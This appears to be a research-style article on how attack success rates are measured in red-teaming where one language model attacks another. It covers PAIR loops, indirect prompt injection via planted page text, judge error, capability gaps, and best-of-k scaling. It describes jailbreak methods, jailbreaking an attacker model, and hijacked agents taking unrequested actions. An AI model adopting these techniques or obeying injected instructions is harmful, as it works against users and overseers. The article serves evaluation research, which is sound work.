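# Attacker strength in tests where one AI model attacks another

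## What does a test with a model attacker measure?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails before someone hostile does. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, first gave this work to people, who typed in awkward requests and noted the responses. Other language models now do much of it. One model, the attacker, writes messages meant to make a second model, the target, misbehave. A judge, which may be a third model, a simple program or a person, decides from the target's response whether the attack succeeded. The usual result is a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR).

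Persuasion tests and alignment audits have the same structure. In a persuasion test, one model argues with another to see whether it will abandon a correct answer or a stated position. In an alignment audit, one model puts another through long conversations and invented situations to look for deceit or other behavior the developer did not intend. Control evaluations, in which a model plays an untrustworthy agent working under supervision, share the problem described here.

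The percentage depends on both the attacker and the target. A target that gives way in 2% of cases may be robust, or it may have faced a weak attacker, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

This was already visible at the start. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher again to write the questions. A smaller model scored the replies for offensiveness. Given only a one-line prompt to list questions, the attacker produced half a million of them, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and the share passed 40%. The chatbot had not changed. (The questions had become rather monotonous, though: 78% of them contained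 the word "invisible".)

### One attack, step by step

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple method called PAIR. In a harmless example, a newspaper has trained its chatbot to refuse to give away the day's crossword answers, and the attacker has to extract the answer to 14 across.

The attacker proposes a message, perhaps written as if from a teacher who needs the word for a lesson. The program running the test sends it to the target, which refuses. The judge reads the message and the response and scores the attempt as a failure. The attacker then receives its own message, the refusal and the score, and revises the message, perhaps into a request for a poem whose first letters spell the word. The loop stops when the judge records a success or the permitted rounds run out. The attacker keeps the whole history,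 but the target receives each message without the earlier ones. For each goal, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, with up to three rounds in each, so the target received at most 90 messages.

Newer attackers do more within the loop of trying and revising an attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that writes its attack to a file, tries it on the target through a software tool, reads what the target did and feedback from judge models, then edits the file and tries again. In training, the earlier tries were practice, and only the version it finally submitted earned a reward.

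The crossword trick is a jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to give help it is trained to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read, so that the agent acts against its own user. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize a recipe page, and the page's author has hidden a line in it telling AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of flour. If the summary recommends the flour, the injection has worked. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to agents receiving trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input.

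Whether an attack counts also depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what it wants, and what it knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. For the crossword, the threat model might describe a reader with a free account who wants one answer, has never seen the chatbot's instructions and can send 20 messages a day. GPT-Red's typical threat model let it alter one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks threw out attacks that broke the rules. Without such checks, an attack can count as a success even if it edits something no real adversary could reach.

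An attack is static or adaptive depending on whether the attacker adjusts it to the target's responses. A tester who collects 100 wordings that fooled last year's chatbots and sends them unchanged is using a static attack set. An attacker that notices the chatbot refusing every message with the word "answer" in it, and drops the word, is making an adaptive attack. Using a model as the attacker does not necessarily make the attack adaptive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) classes a model that rewrites a request once, without seeing the target's response, as static.

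### What the rate counts

Suppose the test covers 50 crossword clues, with three attempts at each, and the attacker succeeds on 12 attempts across 10 clues. The attack success rate (ASR) is 12 out of 150, or 8%, when counted over attempts, and 10 out of 50, or 20%, when counted over clues. The second figure is an ASR@3. In general, ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

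Published "attack success rates" mostly count goals reached rather than individual attacks that worked, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is one exception. It counts attempts, and reports that static disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 80 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. But the test sent each of its 7,826 harmful requests in six disguises. If every success came from a different request, 1.0% of requests got through, six times the rate per attempt.

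The judge adds its own error. Let α be the true share of successes, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per case, the expected measured rate is then

measured ASR = t·α + f·(1 − α).

Chao and colleagues checked candidate judges against human labels on 100 examples and chose one that raised few false alarms (f = 7%) but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks (t = 53%). With those error rates, a true rate of 50% would be measured as 30%. A judge can also bias a comparison between two targets even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two targets both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts failures on one target and undercounts them on the other.

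The method of judging success can greatly change the measured attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its average success rate was 96.0% when any response without stock refusal phrases counted as a success, and 2.7% when a model graded the content. On one target, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

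Some tests therefore use a quick judge to steer the attacker and a stricter one to count successes at the end. Franco's final judge was a panel of five models, at least four of which had to agree. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes that the quick judge flagged, depending on the attack and target.

### Two targets, two attackers

Even with a perfect judge, the result would depend partly on the attacker. The numbers in this table are invented. Both attackers try the same 100 test cases on both targets, with the same number of attempts, and a perfect judge reports the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds.

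| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1: static list of known jailbreaks | 2% | 15% |
| Attacker 2: revises after each refusal | 60% | 25% |

A company that used only the first attacker would call Target A safe and prefer it to Target B, but with only the second attacker it would call A unsafe and prefer B. The targets are the same in both rows. A plausible explanation is that A's developer trained it to refuse the exact wordings on the list, while B's developer focused less on known wordings and more on the underlying requests.

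CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that particular model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so the 11% figure understated how vulnerable the agent was. The attackers here were people, but a test with a model attacker can understate a target's vulnerability in the same way.

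The data of Nguyen and colleagues contain a fairly clear example of the reversal, although they do not present it as one. They ran an attack called DeepInception, which wraps each request in a fixed science-fiction template, and another called PAP, in which a model rewords the request using five persuasion techniques. The same model judged the results of both attacks. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests against the open model Vicuna-7B and 50% against Qwen3-8B, so Vicuna looked safer. PAP succeeded on 100% against Vicuna and 36% against Qwen3, so Qwen3 looked safer. Each attack was tried on 50 requests per model, so the first gap is only nine requests and could partly be chance, but the second is 32 requests and is very unlikely to be chance.

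Two models that seem equally robust against one attacker can also differ against another. In Franco's study, a search that develops several lines of revised prompts and drops the weak ones succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against the newer Claude Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback, succeeded on 3.0% against Opus 4.8 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. Even these comparisons are not perfectly matched, because Franco replaced the attacker model before testing Fable 5.1, when the old one was no longer the strongest available. He therefore describes his comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 as one between pairs of target and attacker, which seems the right unit for all tests of this kind.

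### What makes an attacker strong

A test with a model attacker measures, first of all, the attacker's general ability, meaning the knowledge and reasoning that ordinary benchmarks measure. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried more than 600 pairings of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* and found that models with higher benchmark scores were generally better attackers.

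An attacker model must be willing to write attacks as well as able to. A model with ordinary safety training may refuse, and a careless tester would then mistake its refusal for robustness in the target. Panfilov and colleagues dealt with this by briefly retraining their 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed most of the reluctance and largely preserved ability. Another solution is to use a helpful-only model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers have such models in house, but outsiders mostly have to use altered open models, as Franco did.

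Researchers can also train a model specifically to attack, and that training produced the increase from 3.7% to over 40% in the Gopher experiment.

An attacker's strength also depends on what it can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: full access to the target's internal workings, access to its outputs and the probabilities behind them, and access to the finished output alone. Feedback helps even when access stays the same. Wallace and colleagues gave a helpful-only attacker the same number of queries to a target in two conditions. In one, it made independent attempts; in the other, it saw each result before writing the next attack. ASR was higher when the attacker saw the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

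The attack budget is the limit on the attacker's attempts, queries to the target, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), computation or working hours. When CAISI raised the number of attempts at each of five hijacking tasks from one to 25, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The last component is fit to the defense, meaning how closely the attack matches the target's weak points. Better fit raised CAISI's figure from 11% to 81%. A general description of the attacker is least likely to reveal this component, since a very capable model with a large budget may still use all of it on an approach that the target's developer has already blocked.

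### Why a failed attack proves so little

Chouldechova and colleagues call a successful attack an existence proof. If the judge was right and the attacker kept to the threat model, the weakness exists, whether the attacker was brilliant or lucky. A failed attack shows only that one attacker, on one budget, did not find a weakness. Similarly, Perez and colleagues say that if no question draws a harmful reply, that is evidence of low risk on the kind of questions tested.

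Let S(T, A) be the true success rate of attacker A against target T. For security, the quantity of interest is the largest value of S(T, A) over every attacker that the threat model allows. A single test estimates S(T, A) for one attacker, so, apart from sampling and judging errors, it gives a lower bound on that maximum. Lower bounds for two targets don't establish which target has the higher maximum, which is why the rows of the invented table can disagree. Running ten thousand test cases instead of one hundred gives a more precise success rate for the attacker tested, but doesn't show how often a better attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero.

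Successful attacks are also limited as evidence, because they show that a weakness exists but not how common it is. Knowing only that a weakness exists does little to distinguish current models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Distinguishing the models therefore required comparing success rates, which depend on the attacker as well as the model.

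Timm and colleagues build the asymmetry into a minimum standard for safeguards, which can show that a model is weak but can't guarantee that it is secure. They searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that work on more than 75% of requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques were universal, as were 385 of 500 combinations put together by experts. Neither search found any that were universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but both searches were static by design. Franco's adaptive search got harmful responses from Fable 5 on 393 of 7,826 requests, or 5.0%. The two findings are compatible, since Franco counted single requests across ten kinds of harm, and only four of the 393 concerned cybersecurity. But nobody could have predicted Franco's result from the static searches alone.

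## How much does the attacker's general ability change the result?

Panfilov and colleagues made the fullest measurement, pairing 22 attackers with 29 targets. They used four attack methods in which the attacker writes its messages in ordinary language, roughly as a human red-teamer would. The harmful requests were the first 50 in HarmBench, a standard list of things a safe model should refuse, and the attacker had up to 25 attempts at each. A judge that took no part in the attack counted the successes. This matters because an attacker that keeps revising its messages to score well with one judge may exploit that judge's mistakes instead of the target's weaknesses.

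The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with thousands of questions on subjects from law and psychology to physics. Higher-scoring attackers did better on average, and success fell steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's. With 50 requests, an attack success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the pattern across all the pairings is stronger evidence than the result of any single pairing.

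### Attackers that decline to attack

The comparison was fair only because Panfilov and colleagues had first trained their attackers to refuse far less often. Suppose a model refuses to try in 85% of cases and succeeds in 68% of the rest. Its measured ASR is 0.15 × 68%, or about 10%, so it looks like a worse attacker than a much less able model that always tries and succeeds in 20% of cases.

In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how targets' resistance changes over long conversations, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Refusal rates also vary between model families. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a training scheme in which one model plays both attacker and target. As the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25% of the time, and a version modified to remove refusals still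 refused 7% of the time. Qwen models did not have this problem. Comparing Llama and Qwen attackers without adjusting for refusals would therefore partly measure how cautious their developers had been.

In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025) ran over 6,000 exchanges between models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters and had three judges score the harm in the responses. Average harm rose with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's (correlation 0.51) and fell as the attacker itself refused more often (correlation −0.93). The two correlations may not be strictly comparable, and size is only a loose proxy for ability, but willingness seems to have mattered at least as much as relative size among these attackers.

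An attacker can also hold back without refusing outright. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models that were given written instructions, with no retraining, to jailbreak nine targets in ten-turn conversations. DeepSeek-R1 drew a response with the highest possible harm score on 90% of the 70 harmful requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%. Qwen3 235B did so on 13%, although it was a large and capable model for its time. It often told the target its plan, despite instructions to keep it hidden, and sometimes lost track of its role and steered the conversation toward safety.

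The successful attackers behaved differently after a jailbreak worked. Once DeepSeek-R1 had identified a successful jailbreak, it often withdrew on ethical grounds or switched to summarizing what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop, while Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more. DeepSeek-R1 therefore ranks first by share of requests, but Grok 3 Mini ranks first by average harm per turn (2.19 against DeepSeek-R1's 1.85, on a scale from 0 to 5). Which is the stronger attacker depends on whether the tester cares about the worst single response or the whole conversation.

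Testers who can't retrain a model have found other ways around its reluctance to attack. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) jailbroke the attacker before using it against the target. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once jailbroken, reached an ASR of 97.5% against GPT-4o. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) described the task to the attacker as a defensive security assessment in a sealed-off environment.

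Any of these remedies may be incomplete. The ADVERSA attacker, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was retrained to attack, still sometimes refused or drifted from its objective. Each of its training examples was a single message, while the test ran for up to ten rounds. Testers should therefore report the attacker's own refusal rate along with the ASR.

### From the capability gap to a success rate

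With refusals mostly out of the way, Panfilov and colleagues could relate success to the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target. They define it as

gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The logit stretches the scale near its ends. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, and on the logit scale that is nearly four times as large a step as going from 50% to 55%.

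They then fit a straight line for each target:

logit(ASR) = slope × gap + intercept.

The slope measures how quickly the success rate rises as the attacker's score increases relative to the target's. The intercept determines the success rate when the two scores are equal. In the median fit, the slope is 1.73 and the intercept is −0.79.

An attacker that scores 0.80 and a target that scores 0.62 have logits of 1.39 and 0.49, a gap of 0.90. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives 0.76, which converts from a logit to an ASR of 68%. The same steps produce the other rows.

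| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | logit(ASR) | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | −2.34 | 9% |

In the last two rows, which share a target, swapping the weaker attacker for the stronger one raises the ASR from 9% to 31%. Against the target that scores 0.62, the same swap raises it from 31% to 68%. On this fit, raising the attacker's benchmark score by 18 points more than triples the ASR against the harder target and more than doubles it against the easier one.

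The formula also implies that a test result goes out of date. A deployed target's score stays the same while new attackers appear with higher scores, so the predicted ASR rises. Panfilov and colleagues draw this conclusion about open models in particular, because anyone can download a strong one and remove its refusals.

### How far to trust the formula

An earlier version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, called the relationship a "scaling law". The revised title uses the safer word "trends".

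The median fit is a fair illustration of how the gap between attacker and target affects the attack success rate (ASR), but its prediction for a particular model could be very far off, partly because targets vary so much. The intercepts for individual targets run from −4.15 to 2.98, which correspond to ASRs of about 2% and 95% when attacker and target have equal scores. Most of the intercepts are positive, so an attacker of equal ability would succeed more than half the time against most of these targets, compared with 31% of the time in the median fit.

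The early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their benchmark scores would predict, probably because Meta had trained them to refuse very readily. A weak model can be hard to jailbreak if it refuses almost anything suspicious. The target's MMLU-Pro score doesn't measure this tendency, so the formula can account for it only in the intercept, which a tester can learn only by attacking the model.

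Nobody in this study made one attacker more able while holding everything else fixed, so the results don't establish that ability itself produces better attacks. Models with higher scores also tend to be newer and larger, follow long instructions better and have more text about jailbreaks in their training data, and any of these might be the cause. Developers also put more work into safety training over the years in which scores rose, so a more able target may resist because it recognizes what the attacker is doing, or just because its developer spent more effort on refusals. Only the first explanation implies that targets will become more robust as they become more able.

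Stronger attackers may succeed because they are better at persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than on the science parts, and they suggest that developers measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers behaved consistently with this explanation, using flattery or rapport-building in 85% of cases and an educational or research framing in 69%. However, their instructions already listed most of these techniques, so this is not good evidence that the models worked out the psychology for themselves. The difference in correlations is also suggestive at best, because Panfilov and colleagues had only 22 attackers, whose scores in different subjects tend to rise together, and multiple-choice questions don't directly measure the ability to persuade.

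In some tests, the attacker's general ability seems to matter little. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) describes an automated search for jailbreaks in classical Chinese, tested with different models writing the prompts. With DeepSeek-Chat, the search succeeded on 100% of requests against each of three targets. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, by then a very old model, it succeeded on 96% to 100%, and with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 94% to 96%. The researchers conclude that success depends on the range of strategies rather than the particular model that writes the prompts.

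That may well be true of this attack, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because when every attacker succeeds almost every time, their success rates can't differ much. The result does show that a weak model can break an easy target if its search method is good enough. Training can also make an attacker more successful. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that training raised an attacker's average ASR from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had practiced.

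### A test with current models

The closest thing to a replication on 2026 models is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which tests indirect prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. In each of its 100 scenarios, an agent works on a user's task and reads a tool response that the attacker has altered. The attacker tries to make the agent take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording someone's blood pressure in a health tracker when the task is to book a tutoring session. A program checks whether the agent took exactly that action, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion. The harmless goals should also give a safety-trained attacker less reason to decline.

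Sixteen copies of the attacker model work on each scenario in eight teams of two, share notes and see which attempts have come closest. The researchers report the share of scenarios in which the target resisted. The figures below subtract that share from 100% to give the attack success rate over the first 150 attempts (ASR@150).

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
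|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is the strongest attacker. It succeeded in 66% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 23% to 27% for the three Flash attackers. None of the Flash attackers succeeded against Argon in any scenario, so a developer who tested Argon only with them would have recorded perfect scores. Argon succeeded against a copy of itself in 34% of scenarios when given 320 attempts instead of 150.

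The three Flash models barely differ as attackers, averaging 58%, 58% and 61% over the seven targets. These differences are probably too small to interpret. Kurakin and colleagues list a 3.8 Flash attacker against a 3.6 Flash target twice, once at 89% and once at 83%, so a figure can move by six points for reasons other than the attacker's identity. The attacker's ability mattered mainly against targets of middling robustness, as one would expect from an S-shaped curve like the one Panfilov and colleagues fit. Against the least robust targets, every attacker came close to 100%.

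Differences between targets are harder to explain by a capability gap between attacker and target. When a Gemini model attacks a copy of itself, the gap is zero, yet the attack success rate (ASR) was 83% for 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. The open model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22%. Yet when 3.8 Flash was the attacker, it hijacked Kimi K3 in 93% of scenarios and its own copy in 27%. These results support the suspicion that a target's robustness comes largely from what its developer trained it to resist, and that in older data the target's benchmark score was partly a proxy for that training.

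The attacker's ability is the better-supported explanation, because Kurakin and colleagues looked at what Argon did differently and the differences are recognizable uses of planning and judgment. Its copies checked the shared ranking of attempts more often and converged sooner on the promising ones. They were also better at making the planted action look like a step the user's task required, and at wording it to avoid suspicion.

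A second experiment supports this. The attackers normally started with a collection of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. With 3.8 Flash as the target, removing the collection cut the 3.8 Flash attacker's success rate from 27% to 9% but barely changed Argon's, which went from 66% to 65%. The weaker attacker's greater reliance on supplied strategies would also explain why these results differ from those of the classical Chinese search, where the strategies may have accounted for most of the success of weak and strong models alike. When the attackers started with no strategies but could save whatever worked for later scenarios, 3.8 Flash reached 39% and Argon 95%.

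### Choosing a yardstick for strong models

MMLU-Pro was a sensible measure of ability for a study that covered both weak and strong models, but it is poor at distinguishing the best current attackers. In Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro* ranking, the three highest scores are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%. Against a target scoring 89.5%, the median fit predicts nearly the same ASR for these attackers, 32% for one scoring 89.8% and 31% for one scoring 89.5%.

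Yet current models differ greatly as attackers. For the slope of 1.73 to account for the jump from 27% to 66% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker that started at 89.5% on MMLU-Pro would have to reach about 96%. This assumes that a slope measured on jailbreaks also applies to prompt injection, which nobody has shown. Because the gap is calculated from logits, an error of one point in a score of 90% shifts it more than two and a half times as much as the same error in a score of 62%. Benchmark noise therefore has more effect where the real differences between models have shrunk.

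Other benchmarks have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, and that users' ratings of the leading models are converging. Replacing MMLU-Pro with a harder general test would therefore help only for a while.

A benchmark closer to the work of attacking may predict attack success better. Kurakin and colleagues compared five attackers on ExploitBench. Argon scored 87% and was the best attacker, and the two lowest scorers, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, were the worst. GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Kimi K3 32%, but they were about equally good at hijacking agents, with success rates of 89% and 91% against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3% each against Argon. Five attackers are too few to settle whether ExploitBench predicts attack success, and the correlation depends heavily on Argon. Still, the models'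 ExploitBench scores span 65 points, so a tester could at least see that Argon was far ahead of the others.

### The judge inside the loop

Panfilov and colleagues separately varied the ability of the judge that scores attempts during an attack, which might matter as much as the attacker's ability. A better judge raised ASR@1 but hardly changed ASR@25.

This is probably because a good judge helps mainly by picking out the attacker's best attempt. That is useful when only one attempt counts. When a success on any of 25 attempts counts, the attacker only needs to write one message that works, whether or not the judge notices it. A strong judge apparently did little to help the attacker write better messages.

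The choice of judge therefore matters most when the threat model allows few attempts, for example because the service suspends accounts after several suspicious requests. A company that reports ASR@1 should describe the judge in the loop as carefully as the attacker. With 25 attempts per request, a tester can probably use a cheaper judge in the loop, as long as a reliable one counts the successes afterwards.

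The finding may not extend to judges that return more than a score. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) proposes a judge for attacks with few queries that gives the attacker feedback along several dimensions. Its main experiments use the same attacker for every method, the fairly old Mixtral-8x7B, and compare only the first ten queries to the target. This is a sensible way to separate the value of the feedback from the attacker's ability. The judge can also matter in training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, using the target as the judge generally worked better than using a standard Qwen3-8B model.

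### Will people still be able to break strong models?

Panfilov and colleagues use their fit to forecast how human red-teamers will compare with future models. They assume a human MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 to put people on the same scale as the models. Because models are improving faster than people, the gap between a human attacker and the newest target should shrink and then turn negative.

On the median fit, a human attacker with an assumed score of 0.898 would succeed on 89% of requests against a target that scores 0.62, 64% against one that scores 0.80, 31% against one that matches the human's score, and 11% against one that scores 0.95. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which tops Artificial Analysis' ranking, also scores 0.898, so by the forecast's own measure the leading models have already caught up with the human.

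Some recent evidence is consistent with this. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public red-teaming contest, the Gray Swan Arena, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and they describe human red-teaming there as close to saturation. But this was a static test that replayed attacks people had already written, so it is weak evidence of what the same people could achieve by working on the new models directly. Argon's 34% success rate against a copy of itself also doesn't prove that it is a better attacker than the contestants, because it could revise its attacks and only had to trigger harmless actions, which a target has less reason to resist.

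The forecast is weakest in how it treats the human attacker. Few people could score 0.898 across law, chemistry and economics, and those who could would not necessarily be good at red-teaming. A skilled red-teamer may know little chemistry but a great deal about how chatbots fail. The fit comes entirely from language models, in which knowledge, reasoning and skill at attacking tend to rise together, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for people. If the intercept for a new target is positive, as it was for most targets in the study, a person whose "ability" equals the target's would succeed more than half the time, not 31%.

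Human attackers' ability also isn't fixed, because people share what they learn about a target and use tools. A red-teamer who directs a swarm of Argon agents can draw on the agents' ability as well as her own, and the forecast doesn't include a score for that combination. The forecast is most plausible for the case it assumes, in which a person types messages to a chatbot without help. Testers can give people and model attackers the same task to measure whether people do worse against current targets.

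## How much do more attempts and more computation change the result?

Gemini 4 Argon's success rate against a copy of itself rose from 13% to 34% when the attack budget increased from 150 to 320 attempts, with nothing else changed. Published tests allow between one and 10,000 attempts per case, so comparing them requires a way to convert the success rate at one budget to the rate at another.

### From one attempt to a hundred

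Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds on a test case. If attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. When every case has the same p, it follows that

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Real test cases differ. A request for an insulting poem and a request for help with a chemical weapon are unlikely to have the same p. The correct calculation works out (1 − p)^k for each case separately and then takes the average:

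ASR@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k.

The difference can be very large, as these invented test sets show.

| Test set | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has p = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| A tenth of cases have p = 10%, the rest have p = 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One case in a hundred always falls, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who makes one attempt per case gets the same result for all three. Extra attempts help only on cases where the attack can still succeed, and in the second row it can never succeed on nine-tenths of the cases. Less extreme mixtures behave similarly because attacks succeed early on the easy cases, so later attempts go to cases that are harder than average. For independent attempts, putting the average p into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on ASR@k, which is exact only when all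 cases have the same p.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exception for a service that receives a stream of attacks. If the attacker aims each message at a randomly chosen request and needs only one success on any of them, the chance of success depends only on the average p, and 100 messages produce at least one success with probability 63% in every row of the table. The odds differ greatly between the three rows for an attacker who needs one particular answer, so the appropriate calculation depends on the threat model.

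### The Claude Opus 4.5 curve

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with 10 and 63.0% with 100 on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The attacks came from an online arena where thousands of expert red-teamers refine attacks on leading models, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models.

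Press reports disagree about which test produced these figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark, which fits the system card. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* attributes them to coding tests with Shade, an adaptive attacker from the same firm. That can't be right, because the system card lists the Shade coding results separately, and they are much lower, at 10.0% after 200 attempts with extended thinking and 17.5% without it.

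If every case were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a first-attempt success rate of 4.7% would lead to 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured curve stays close to this prediction for ten attempts, then drops well below it. Attempts 2 to 10 each succeeded on about 3.9% of the remaining cases on average, compared with about 0.65% for attempts 11 to 100.

A simple mixture reproduces the curve. In the last column of this table, 63% of cases have p = 7.5% and the other 37% are immune.

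| Attempts | Measured | All cases alike | 63% vulnerable, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The good fit doesn't prove that any case is immune. If attacks on the 37% succeeded once in every 10,000 attempts, ASR@100 would be 63.4%, close to the measured figure, but ASR@10,000 would be about 86%. Three data points can't show what happens beyond the last one. Even cases that are immune to this collection of attacks might not be immune to others, and Anthropic warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

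The choice of k also affects how Opus 4.5 compares with its rivals. Simon Willison describes Anthropic's chart, in which the attack success rates are 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8% for GPT-5.1. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded a little over a third as often as attacks on Gemini 3 Pro at one attempt, and about two-thirds as often at 100 attempts. Opus 4.5 is more robust on either measure, but quoting ASR@1 makes its relative advantage look larger.

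The Shade results at large k also seem to rest on few cases. In the tests where the model operates a computer, the success rates after 200 attempts are 0%, 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%. These are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so there may have been as few as 14 scenarios. Anthropic's added safeguards cut the first-attempt rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%, but after 200 attempts the rate was 85.7% without them and 92.9% with them. That rise could come from a single scenario, so it is not evidence that the safeguards did harm. The high rate with safeguards does suggest that they gave little protection against a persistent attacker.

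### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

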